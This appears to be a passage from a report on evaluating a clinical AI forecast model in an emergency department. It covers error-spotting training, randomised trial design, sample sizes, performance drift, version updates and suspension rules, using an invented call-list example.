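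Practice with planted errors should score both the wrong forecasts a nurse accepts and the good ones a nurse rejects. If six of 20 forecasts were wrong and the score counted only the wrong ones caught, a nurse could get full marks by rejecting all 20, including the 14 good ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors are trained to use AI. That is encouraging, but it concerns training in general, not practice with planted errors.

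Practice with wrong forecasts is probably the most worthwhile of these measures, because it also shows how often staff accept them. If nurses accept four of the six wrong forecasts, the department knows before the pilot that its statement of limits isn't working.

### Should a model have to explain itself?

Some researchers would not let a model such as Curiosity influence important decisions. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes settings and to use models that are interpretable from the start. She argued that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, the original would be unnecessary. Supporters can add that no test covers every kind of patient, so clinicians need some way to notice when a forecast makes no sense. Patients may also reasonably expect a reason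 for a decision about them, and American law exempts some clinical software from device regulation only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

Others think that proven performance is the better safeguard. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to give reliable reasons for individual decisions, and that hospitals should insist on thorough validation. Doctors have long prescribed drugs before anyone understood how they worked, because trials showed the drugs were effective. In the 2023 experiment, clinicians who were given explanations still followed the biased model, which also counts against requiring explanations before a model can be used.

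The comparison with drugs favours testing, but it also sets a strict standard. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and the drug stays the same from year to year. By the same standard, a hospital that relies on Curiosity's performance has to establish it for each use, and again for each new version. For a very rare outcome, the hospital may never have enough cases to do this. An explanation can't replace the missing evidence, because a convincing reason for an untested forecast could mislead a clinician.

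Use of the model for the phone calls should depend on its tested performance, and analysts should use explanation methods to find faults such as reliance on billing codes. Rudin's argument still applies when a readable model does nearly as well. In the invented test, the rule based on earlier visits, which any nurse can understand, had about half of Curiosity's net benefit, a gap equivalent to roughly eight correctly flagged patients per 1,000 discharges. If the gap had been one patient, the department should have chosen the rule.

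## Testing whether patients do better

A hospital that has validated a forecast, designed a clear list and trained the nurse still has to test whether the phone calls help patients. This means comparing patients whose care the forecast influenced with similar patients whose care it didn't.

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a generative record model. Researchers tested Curiosity and ETHOS against past records, and no staff acted on the forecasts. The nearest evidence comes from conventional systems that warn of deterioration on hospital wards. Studies of these systems show that good forecasts don't reliably lead to better results for patients, and they show how to run a trial inside record software. They can't show how many returns a call list would prevent, because the patients, the time scale and the action are all different.

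### Why a good forecast may not help

In the department's retrospective test, 24 of the 40 patients who returned each quarter were on the list, and the nurse would reach about 12 of them. If five of those 12 will need a hospital bed for a chronic illness whatever the nurse says, and three get worse so fast that they return the same evening, the calls can prevent at most four admissions a quarter.

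A call may not help the highest-risk patients most. Someone with a 6% risk who misunderstood the discharge instructions could gain more from a five-minute call than someone with a 30% risk and advanced cancer. Curiosity ranks patients by risk, so the patient with a 6% risk gets no call.

Counting admissions can even make a good call look like a failure. If the nurse hears that a man's pain has moved to the lower right of his abdomen and tells him to come back, surgeons may remove his appendix before it bursts. But the record will then show a return with admission, which the calls were supposed to prevent.

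### Forecasts that come true because staff believe them

A forecast can harm patients when staff respond to a poor outlook by withdrawing care. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) give the example of a hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with better forecasts. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, but they also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people who gain most from it.

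An invented example shows why nobody might notice. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 40 of the patients with fast-growing tumours and 70 of those with slow-growing ones survive six months. Without radiotherapy, the figures are 20 and 70. The new policy therefore reduces survivors from 110 to 90, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because patients with poor forecasts die more often than before. A committee that watched only the AUROC would think the model was improving.

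A calibration check would show that something had changed, since patients given a 40% chance of survival now survive 20% of the time. But good calibration doesn't prove success either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the new policy has made no difference to the outcome. Either staff treat patients as they did before, or the changes in treatment have no effect. If patients with a forecast of 12% still return 12% of the time once the calls begin, the calls aren't preventing admissions. If the calls do work, the forecasts will look too high, which complicates later monitoring.

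The proofs cover a simple case, in which the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model relies on a single yes-or-no feature. In that case, the AUROC should fall when the hospital starts giving a helpful treatment to its high-risk patients. A new coding rule could cause the same fall in a real department, so the department can't use the AUROC to tell whether patients are better off.

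The danger is realistic for some uses of Curiosity. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are already meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment expected to be futile. A forecast of death could similarly influence who gets an intensive care bed. If doctors treated one group of patients badly in the past, an accurate model will forecast worse outcomes for that group, and withholding care on that basis will continue the harm. The abdominal pain calls are much safer because they only add care.

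### Alerts at eleven New Jersey hospitals

In a 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, Nahass and colleagues found fewer deaths after the introduction of automatic alerts based on the Epic Deterioration Index. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the software recalculates this score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record and notifies the rapid response team's mobile devices when the score passes 60.

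RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the alerts to 18.6% afterwards. Rapid response teams attended 37.5% of these patients' stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The widely quoted 18% is a reduction in the odds of death after adjusting for differences between patients. The unadjusted reduction is about 24%, so some of the improvement came from having patients who were less likely to die anyway. With a starting risk of 23.1%, the adjusted reduction means a drop of about 3.3 percentage points, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients. That would be a very large benefit if the alerts caused it.

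Comparing earlier and later patients can't establish that they did, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" it. Adjustment accounts only for measured differences. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the health system was also due to finish installing Epic's record software in October 2024, so some hospitals may have changed record systems at around the same time. And if newly trained nurses measured vital signs more often, more people with a brief abnormal reading would have passed 60 and been counted as "high-risk", which would have lowered that group's death rate even if no lives had been saved.

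RWJBarnabas Health credits the improvement to a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts and automatic notifications, so a hospital that switched on only the score shouldn't expect the same result. The score's accuracy doesn't explain the improvement either. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores at seven Yale New Haven hospitals, and the Epic index was among the worst, with an AUROC of 0.808.

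### What randomised trials found

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) has the strongest evidence of benefit. The trial tested a model that learns from how nurses document care. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check more often and write more, sometimes well before the vital signs change. The software turned these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, updated hourly.

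The researchers randomly assigned 37 hospital units to show the icon and 37 to carry on as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. There were 181 deaths among 33,024 stays with the icon (0.55%) and 265 among 27,869 without it (0.95%). NEJM Journal Watch calculates this as one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Patients also went home sooner, after an average of 158 hours instead of 173. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, so a hospital that measured harm by those transfers would have judged the system a failure.

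Some of the fall in deaths may come from the way the researchers counted them. They included a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so they did not count patients who died after an unplanned transfer to intensive care, and the icon increased such transfers. This can't explain the whole difference, because the units with the icon had only about 58 extra transfers but 133 fewer deaths than the roughly 314 expected at the usual-care rate. The researchers also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any serious event. If the icon led teams to discuss such orders earlier, the figures for the units with the icon would have left out more dying patients.

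A trial at the University of Virginia found no benefit from displaying patients' changing risk of deterioration. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) displayed the risk for only some beds on an 85-bed heart ward. Groups of three to five beds switched at random every two months, according to Veeva, which lists clinical trials. Over 10,422 visits, the display made no difference to deaths, emergency operations or other signs of deterioration. Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with a display, often because they were sicker, and the analysis excluded those patients. Keim-Malpass and colleagues acknowledge that this undermined the randomisation.

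The result may not be due to the display being passive, meaning that nobody had to respond to it. The CONCERN icon was also passive, and those hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to deterioration. Sending alerts straight to a response team doesn't guarantee success. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* compared patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital whose alerts went to the rapid response team with patients whose alerts were hidden. Among the 571 patients, 17.8% of the alert group and 18.2% of the other group went to intensive care. With so few patients, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a worthwhile effect.

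Other results are just as mixed. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 15,965 patients, in which doctors received warnings about hospital patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death. The trial met its main goal. But *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, found limited and inconsistent evidence that warning scores improve outcomes. A hospital therefore can't assume that Curiosity will help just because another prediction system did.

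### Choosing a design

Forecasts are easier to randomise than most treatments because the record software can calculate one for every patient, as in silent running, and use a random number to decide which ones to show staff.

| Design | When it is feasible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise patients | One person acts on one patient at a time, as with the calls | Staff may treat both groups differently after learning from the forecasts |
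| Randomise wards or teams | Everyone on a ward sees the same display | Needs many wards, and patients move between them |
| Introduce the tool in steps, in random order | Several sites will all get the tool eventually | Other changes over time can look like an effect |
| Compare patients just above and just below the threshold | Staff act at a fixed threshold | Only patients near the threshold provide evidence |
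| Compare before and after | Any hospital can do it | Anything else that changed may be the cause |

Randomising patients suits the abdominal pain calls because the nurse sees only a list. The software can leave half of the flagged patients off it, and nobody will phone them by mistake. Randomising patients suits a ward display less well, because a nurse who learns to spot trouble from one patient's icon will apply the lesson to the next patient. Rossetti and colleagues first planned to compare periods of time, but switched to randomising units when they found it was feasible.

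Stepped introduction works well when a health system can't switch on a model in every hospital at once. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, plan a trial with a stepped introduction in Korea. An earlier study, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, followed 164,761 admissions at three Korean hospitals that started at different times, and found 15% fewer deaths after adjustment. Because the study had only three hospitals, a new ward manager at one of them or a mild flu season could explain much of the difference.

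Comparing patients just above and just below a threshold assumes they are almost alike. If outcomes jump at the score where staff begin to act, the action is the likely cause. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method with the Epic index on four wards, where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. Emergency escalations, such as transfers to intensive care, were 10.4 percentage points lower at the threshold.

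This design fits a generative model unusually well because chance already determines which patients near the threshold get a call. If a patient's model risk is exactly 10%, the forecast could come out at 9% or 11% depending on the random draw of timelines. The department has few patients that close to the threshold, but a large group of hospitals could learn a lot this way without withholding any calls.

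One comparison to avoid is between patients whose alerts staff acted on and patients whose alerts they didn't. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 1.06% of patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But a patient whose heart stops an hour after the alert is likely to be in the second group because staff had little time to respond. The department would make a similar mistake if it compared patients who answered the phone with those who didn't, because some who didn't answer may already be back in hospital.

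### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose the department hopes that the calls will reduce returns with admission from 4% of all discharges to 3%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive result to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here n is 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 5,300. Two groups make 10,600 patients, which is two years and eight months of discharges. Epic will probably have replaced the model by then.

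If the department randomised whole weeks instead of individual patients, it would need more patients. Patients who come in the same week resemble each other slightly, because they share staff and seasonal infections. With 77 patients a week and a correlation of 0.01 between them, the number of patients needed would rise by a factor of 1 + 76 × 0.01 = 1.76, and the trial would take more than four and a half years.

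A trial can be much smaller if it includes only flagged patients. The other 900 get no call in either group, so including them adds chance variation but no information about whether the calls help. The hoped-for drop from 4% to 3% is also unrealistic, because it would mean preventing 10 returns a quarter. The nurse speaks to only about 12 of the patients who would return, so preventing three returns would be a good result.

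| Patients in the trial | Returns prevented per quarter if all flagged patients get a call | Patients needed | Time in one department |
|---|---|---|---|
| All discharges | 10 of 40 | 10,600 | 2.7 years |
| All discharges | 3 of 40 | 129,000 | 32 years |
| Flagged only | 10 of 24 | 480 | 14 months |
| Flagged only | 3 of 24 | 6,100 | 15 years |

Ten similar departments could complete in 18 months the trial that would take one department 15 years. They would all have the same software, so they could share the random allocation and the definition of the outcome. Epic could build both into the product.

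A single department will learn almost nothing by comparing one quarter with the next. Even if the calls have no effect, returns will fall by 10 or more between quarters about one time in seven.

The departments could also choose a more informative outcome, such as days alive and out of hospital in the 30 days after discharge. On this measure, a patient who comes back early and stays two nights scores better than one who comes back late and stays ten. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of sepsis alerts in 598 emergency patients that used this measure over 28 days. The alerts cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3 and raised the median days alive and out of hospital from 22.5 to 24.1. In the review's other randomised sepsis trial, the reported benefit was faster antibiotics, which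 is weaker evidence because faster treatment doesn't always improve recovery.

Before planning any trial, the departments should read existing trials of follow-up calls that didn't use a model to choose patients. If calling everyone doesn't help, using a forecast to choose whom to call can help only if it identifies patients who respond better than average.

### Rules for the pilot

The one-quarter pilot is too small to show whether the calls work. With about 50 flagged patients in each group, the department would expect 12 returns in each if the calls made no difference, and a split of 8 and 16 could still be chance. The department should still randomise patients from the first day, because staff who have phoned every flagged patient for three months will find it hard to stop phoning half of them. Randomising from the start also means the pilot's patients can count towards a later trial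 if the rules stay the same.

| Item | Rule for the abdominal pain pilot |
|---|---|
| Allocation | The software puts a random half of flagged patients on the list. A doctor can still request a call for anyone. |
| Outcome | Share of conversations that lead to a useful change, such as an earlier appointment. The analysts also record days alive and out of hospital. |
| Harms | Two clinicians who don't know who got a call review every death, intensive care admission and emergency operation within 30 days, including among unflagged patients. |
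| Workload | Hours spent, doubled to estimate the full list, and any other work the nurse had to postpone. |
| Equity of benefit | Share of each patient group whom the nurse reached, and share who received the help offered. |
| Suspend the calls | Advice on a call, or someone's reliance on a low forecast, contributed to serious harm; or the nurse phones fewer than 80% of listed patients within two days for two weeks running. |
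| Early success | No early stopping for benefit, however good the figures look. |

The department should also look for harms outside the calls. In a stepped trial of sepsis alerts, *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* includes tracking resistant bacteria and *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics, because alerts can lead doctors to prescribe more antibiotics. The equivalent for the calls is extra emergency visits that end in a scan and no diagnosis, which the analysts can count in both groups.

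*Consent.* The review boards for CONCERN waived individual consent. American research rules allow this if a study poses no more than minimal risk, researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm patients' rights or welfare. There is a good case for waiving consent for the calls, because patients in the comparison group get the same care as everyone did before the pilot, and discussing consent at discharge would itself remind people to watch their symptoms. The hospital should ask its review board instead of deciding for itself that the pilot is routine quality improvement. It can also display a notice about the pilot and let patients opt out. A trial in which a forecast could lead doctors to withhold treatment carries more than minimal risk, so patients or their families would have to agree to it.

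### When weaker evidence is enough

Goldenberg and Wiens, two researchers who build clinical AI, want prospective and ideally randomised evaluation, according to *Is AI in Hospitals Really Helping Patients?* (2026). The trials described here support them. Several well-designed systems with plausible benefits made no measurable difference, and nobody could have told which ones from their accuracy. A useless tool also takes up staff time. The call list needs about 84 hours of a nurse's work a year, which could go to patients in the waiting room. Hospitals rarely get a second chance to randomise, because it is hard to take a tool away from half the patients once everyone uses it.

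The main objection is that hospitals can't run a trial of everything. Rossetti and colleagues cite a 2022 review that found only 41 randomised trials of machine learning in all of health care, and Curiosity alone could make more than 41 different forecasts. The version of a model tested in a three-year trial may also be replaced before the trial ends. Where a mistake wastes only a few minutes on the phone, waiting for proof could deprive patients of a service that probably does some good.

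A trial of the call list mostly tests the calls, which stay the same when Epic updates the model, so the argument about new versions is weaker than it looks. If the new version flags similar patients and ranks them at least as well, much of the result still applies, and the analysts can check both conditions on past records. The objection about numbers is harder to answer, and it justifies asking for more evidence as the possible harm increases.

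A forecast of next month's bed demand needs only an accuracy test, because managers can compare it with the beds they used. For the abdominal pain calls, the department can reasonably start with the retrospective test and the randomised pilot, then join a shared trial if other hospitals will take part. If none will, it can continue the calls for a fixed period, as long as it doesn't tell its board that they prevent admissions. A forecast that leads to invasive tests for pancreatic cancer should be supported by a randomised trial before any hospital uses it routinely. The same applies to any forecast that doctors might use to ration or withdraw treatment, because deaths that resulted from those decisions would make the forecast look accurate.

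## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing the model

The retrospective test, the silent period and the pilot measure how well the forecasts work at the time. Those results can be out of date within months because of drift, which is a change in patients, care or recording that alters a model's performance after validation. A clinic near the invented department might close, so that sicker people come to the emergency department instead. Doctors might start prescribing a drug that often causes stomach pain, or coders might begin recording overnight stays as observation instead of admission. If the laboratory buys a lipase test that gives slightly higher results, some patients will get the token for a higher band without being any sicker. The nurse may start skipping familiar names, and Epic will eventually replace the model.

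*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out that a team can plan better for such changes if it knows about them in advance. The laboratory, coding office and pharmacy should therefore tell the analysts before they change anything the model uses. They will sometimes forget, so the analysts also have to look for the effects of unreported changes.

### How much accuracy hospital models lose

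The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score that forecasts hospital admission or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) followed the score in more than five million veterans a year. The AUROC remained stable, but among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% for scores from 2016 to 14.3% for scores from 2020, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

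Nearly all of this fall happened because there were fewer events. The share of veterans admitted or dying within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mostly during the pandemic, but the score still flagged the highest-scoring tenth. Multiplying the positive predictive value of 18.3% by 3.0/3.8 gives 14.4%. A hospital that monitored only positive predictive value could mistake a year with few admissions for a failing model.

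*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four got worse, although nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table gives each measure at validation, in the first six months of use and afterwards.

| Forecast | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of inpatients within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
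| Sepsis within 6 to 12 hours | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

For deterioration and sepsis, the calibration slope fell clearly within six months, so the forecasts were too extreme, but the AUROC hardly changed. The loss of calibration was more closely linked to missing and late data than to changes in the patients. However, staff acted on some of these forecasts, so successful treatment may explain part of the apparent error.

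*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a similar case, in which a model still ranked patients well but its risk estimates became less accurate. The model forecasts admission from emergency triage and was trained on data from 2016 and 2017. In a simulated run from 2018 to 2023, its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than in training, but the average error in its daily bed forecast rose from 0.04 to 7.4. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did not improve it further (0.892).

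Models can also continue to rank patients well for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models from Hong Kong on patients admitted in 2018. One trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 data. AUROC does not measure calibration, so these results do not show whether the older model's predicted probabilities were still accurate.

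Sometimes the fault starts in another piece of software. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a template change at UW Health in Wisconsin, where an AI tool drafts doctors' notes. After the change, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. Monitoring revealed the problem, and staff redesigned the template and gave more training. If such codes reached Curiosity, its forecasts could get worse even though nobody had changed the model.

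### Who checks what, and when

Stanford Health Care monitors system integrity (whether the software is running properly), performance (whether its output is still accurate) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients) (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*). For every measure, its monitoring plan states when someone reviews it, who must act and what they should do.

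Many hospitals have no such plan. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) and found that hospitals define monitoring tasks poorly, carry them out inconsistently and undervalue them. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that give each model three owners: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. In the invented department, these would be the chief nurse, the senior analyst and the head of IT.

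| Check | Who reads it | What triggers action | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily: missing forecasts, late forecasts and missing types of data | IT analyst on duty | A whole type of data is missing for a day, or a quarter of forecasts take over an hour | Switch to the backup rule and trace the fault |
| Weekly: number of flags and average forecast | Senior analyst | Fewer than 2 or more than 15 flags, or a four-week average forecast more than 1 point from its usual level | Compare the inputs with those of earlier months |
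| Quarterly, once outcomes are complete: calibration and sensitivity | Senior analyst | More than 25 returns among unflagged patients, or sensitivity below 40% over a year | Check the data, then test a new recalibration curve |
| Quarterly: fairness and response to the list | Chief nurse and senior analyst | A patient group falls outside the audit's limits, or the nurse phones under 80% of listed patients within two days | Read a sample of records and observe the work |
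| Yearly: whether the calls are still worthwhile | Full committee | The owner can't justify renewal before the expiry date | Withdraw the forecast |

These limits allow for chance. The department averages just under eight flags a week, so random variation alone would breach the weekly limits about once in two years. Tighter limits would be breached by chance more often, and the analysts would soon ignore the alarms.

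The hospital can calculate the quarterly figures only after the last patients' 30-day follow-up has ended and the coding is complete. Fairness checks need data from several quarters combined, because a small patient group may have only one or two returns in three months.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that when staff actions closely match a model's forecasts, staff may be relying on the model appropriately or too much. If, according to the response figures, the nurse has phoned everyone on the list for three months, the chief nurse should check whether anyone still reads the records before calling.

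### Why a real decline takes so long to detect

Suppose the positive predictive value falls from 24% to 18%, so the nurse now makes more than five calls for each patient who would return, instead of about four. If *p*₀ is the old value and *p*₁ the new one, the number of flagged patients needed to detect the change is

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the same as in the trial calculation. The result is (1.96 × 0.427 + 0.84 × 0.384)² / 0.06², or about 370 patients. At 101 flags a quarter, reaching that number takes eleven months, plus another month for the last outcomes.

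Even this is optimistic, because it treats the original 24% as exact, when the department estimated it from about 800 flagged patients. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate raises the number needed to about 650 patients, or 19 months of flags. With a single quarter's flags, the department could reliably detect only a fall to about 13% or lower.

Checking the model more often doesn't solve the problem. If the analysts ran a separate test every quarter at the 5% level, they would have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. They can limit false alarms by using methods designed for repeated checks, but they would still have too few patients.

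Ten similar departments that pooled their results would flag 370 patients in about five weeks. Pooling works well when a problem has a shared cause, such as a new model version, but it can hide a local fault. If positive predictive value halves to 12% in one department and stays at 24% in the other nine, the pooled figure falls only to 22.8%. The group should therefore publish each department's results next to the total.

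Changes in the inputs show up much sooner than changes in outcomes. The department discharges about 11 patients with abdominal pain a day. If 80% of them normally have a blood test, the chance that none of the 11 has one is 0.2¹¹, or about one in 50 million. A single day without blood results therefore shows that something is wrong with the feed.

*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* applies this idea to a model that forecasts emergency visits by cancer patients within 30 days. The model's developers use leading indicators to check it before the 30 days are over, and lagging indicators once the outcomes are known. Clalit, an Israeli health organisation, found a slower change the same way. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit switched to a new test kit for LDH, an enzyme that rises when tissue is damaged, in March 2023,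 and that results then gradually moved away from their earlier range. After 18 months, the change would have shifted the risk scores of about 1% of patients by more than one percentage point. The effect would have been larger if the model had relied more on LDH.

Analysts can see changes in the inputs sooner than outcomes and use them to decide where to look for problems, but they still need outcomes to decide whether to recalibrate. Some input changes don't make the forecasts worse, and the forecasts can also get worse while every input looks normal. For example, a new treatment might prevent many readmissions without changing anything in the record at discharge.

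### When successful calls make the model look wrong

The calls also change the outcomes that analysts use to check the model. Suppose the calls halved the risk of every flagged patient. Of the 101 patients flagged each quarter, 12 would return instead of 24, so the positive predictive value would fall from 24% to 12%. Sensitivity would fall from 60% (24 of 40) to 43% (12 of 28). The model would appear to be failing, although its forecasts of what would happen without a call were as good as before.

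The department can expect far less than a halving of the risk, because the nurse reaches only about half of the flagged patients. But if the calls prevented even three returns a quarter, the positive predictive value would fall to about 21%, and that drop is half the size of the one the analysts are trying to detect.

Recalibrating on these records would harm patients. Because the calls halve the risk, patients who would have a 15% risk without a call return only 7.5% of the time, and the new curve would lower their forecasts to match. Their forecasts would then fall below the threshold, they would stop getting calls, and their risk would go back to 15%. The next update might raise their forecasts again.

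One department's calls would hardly affect a model trained on more than 100 million patients. But if a thousand hospitals did the same, they would phone about 400,000 flagged patients a year, and Epic would train later versions on what happened to them. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, note that the record may not show that anyone intervened. A later version of Curiosity could then learn that people with these histories do well, but not that this is because a nurse phones them.

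Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend updating a model on a random group of patients whose care the score doesn't influence. The department could leave a random tenth of flagged patients off the call list and see how many return. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) adds that a random group works like a clinical trial, since it shows whether the calls still help.

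The objection to withholding forecasts from a group of patients is that those patients lose the benefit. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, argue that withholding a forecast becomes harder to justify as forecasts become standard care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that having no such group may be worse, because everyone would then get less accurate forecasts. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total cost can grow in proportion to the population raised to the power 2/3. A health system with eight times as many patients would then have four times the total cost, or half as much per patient.

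A single department shouldn't withhold calls from some patients solely for monitoring, because it would put those patients at risk and learn almost nothing. If calling every eligible patient would prevent three readmissions a quarter, withholding calls from a tenth of them would lead to about one preventable readmission a year. With only ten uncalled patients a quarter, the department would need nine years to detect a fall in their readmission rate from 24% to 18%. Ten departments pooling their data could detect it in eleven months.

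*Causal adjustment.* Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the staff's actions prevented and add them back:

corrected positive predictive value = observed value − effect of the model / share of patients flagged.

If the calls prevent 12 returns per 1,000 discharges, the effect is −0.012, and the corrected value is 0.119 + 0.012/0.101, or about 24%, its original value. In simulations, the method recovered the true performance, while the uncorrected figures were badly wrong. But it needs a reliable estimate of the calls' effect, and it assumes that the model affects care only through its flags. It also handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one forecast per visit, so it suits the calls but not a score that updates every 15 minutes.

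*Recording the action.* The call log shows whom the nurse reached and what help they got. The other two remedies depend on this record, but it can't show what would have happened without the call. Simply adding calls to the model's inputs may make the problem worse, for the same reason that an antibiotic order raised the forecast risk in the earlier example.

A shared group of departments can reasonably withhold a tenth of the abdominal pain calls until a trial has measured their benefit. The departments can then use that measurement for causal adjustment and withhold calls only for short periods, to check that the effect hasn't changed. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes periodic tests of this kind. Withholding a sepsis alert that is known to save lives would be wrong even briefly.

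The department can monitor returns among patients below the threshold without using either remedy. These patients get no call unless a doctor requests one, so the calls hardly affect their outcomes. The department expects about 16 returns among them each quarter, and a sudden rise to 30 would be a warning even if the calls were working well.

### One update changes every forecast

Every approved use depends on the same model, so a new version of Curiosity can make some forecasts worse even if it improves them on average. If the forecast is a regulated device, a change control plan may limit what Epic can alter, but the hospital still needs its own contract terms.

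| Item | What the hospital could require |
|---|---|
| Notice | 90 days before a new model version; 30 days before a change to the tokens, code conversion or number of timelines; the same day for a known fault |
| Access for testing | Both versions available on the hospital's records, with the date of the last training record |
| Version record | Every stored forecast labelled with the model version, number of timelines, recalibration curve and threshold |
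| Rollback | A return to the previous version within one working day, for six months after the change |
| Frozen version | The right to keep any approved use on its existing version for a year |

During the notice period, the analysts run a regression test, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. They use the old and new versions to produce forecasts for a fixed set of 2,000 past discharges. If many more patients cross the 10% threshold than the department's repeatability standard allows, an analyst reads some of their records to find out why. The set should include known problem cases, such as patients with no earlier visits and those whose timelines often stop early.

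The fixed set can't show that the new version is more accurate, because the new version's training data may include what happened to these same patients. Old reference cases also can't show whether a system is reliable for the current mix of patients, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) argues in discussing AI systems that check other AI systems. The hospital should therefore run the new version silently beside the old one for three months. Those three months, plus 30 days for the outcomes, are longer than the notice period, so the hospital also needs the right to freeze a version.

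Each approved use should move to the new version only when it passes the test for that use. If each of 30 uses has a 5% chance of failing its test by bad luck, there is a 79% chance that at least one will fail. Repeating any failed test on a second set of records, and counting only a second failure, cuts that to about 7%.

Freezing one version means running two, which takes more computing, and staff may see different forecasts for the same patient on different lists. The frozen version also gets older, although the Hong Kong results suggest that a year's delay would worsen its ranking only slightly. A one-year limit allows enough time for proper tests and stops departments from putting them off indefinitely.

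Changes the hospital makes itself need the same care. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* recommends local review and version tracking not only for the model but also for thresholds, templates and a tool's place in the workflow. If the department raises its threshold to 13% in the same week that Epic changes the model, the analysts won't know which change shortened the list.

### Suspending a forecast

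*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or performance falls outside preset limits. The hospital also has to name people who can suspend the system immediately, because a committee might not meet for a month.

| Event | Who can suspend | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| A required type of data is missing | IT analyst on duty | Forecasts that need it |
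| A repeat check confirms poor calibration or sensitivity | Senior analyst | That forecast, until a correction passes its test |
| A call, or reliance on a low forecast, may have contributed to serious harm | Chief nurse | The list, while the hospital investigates |
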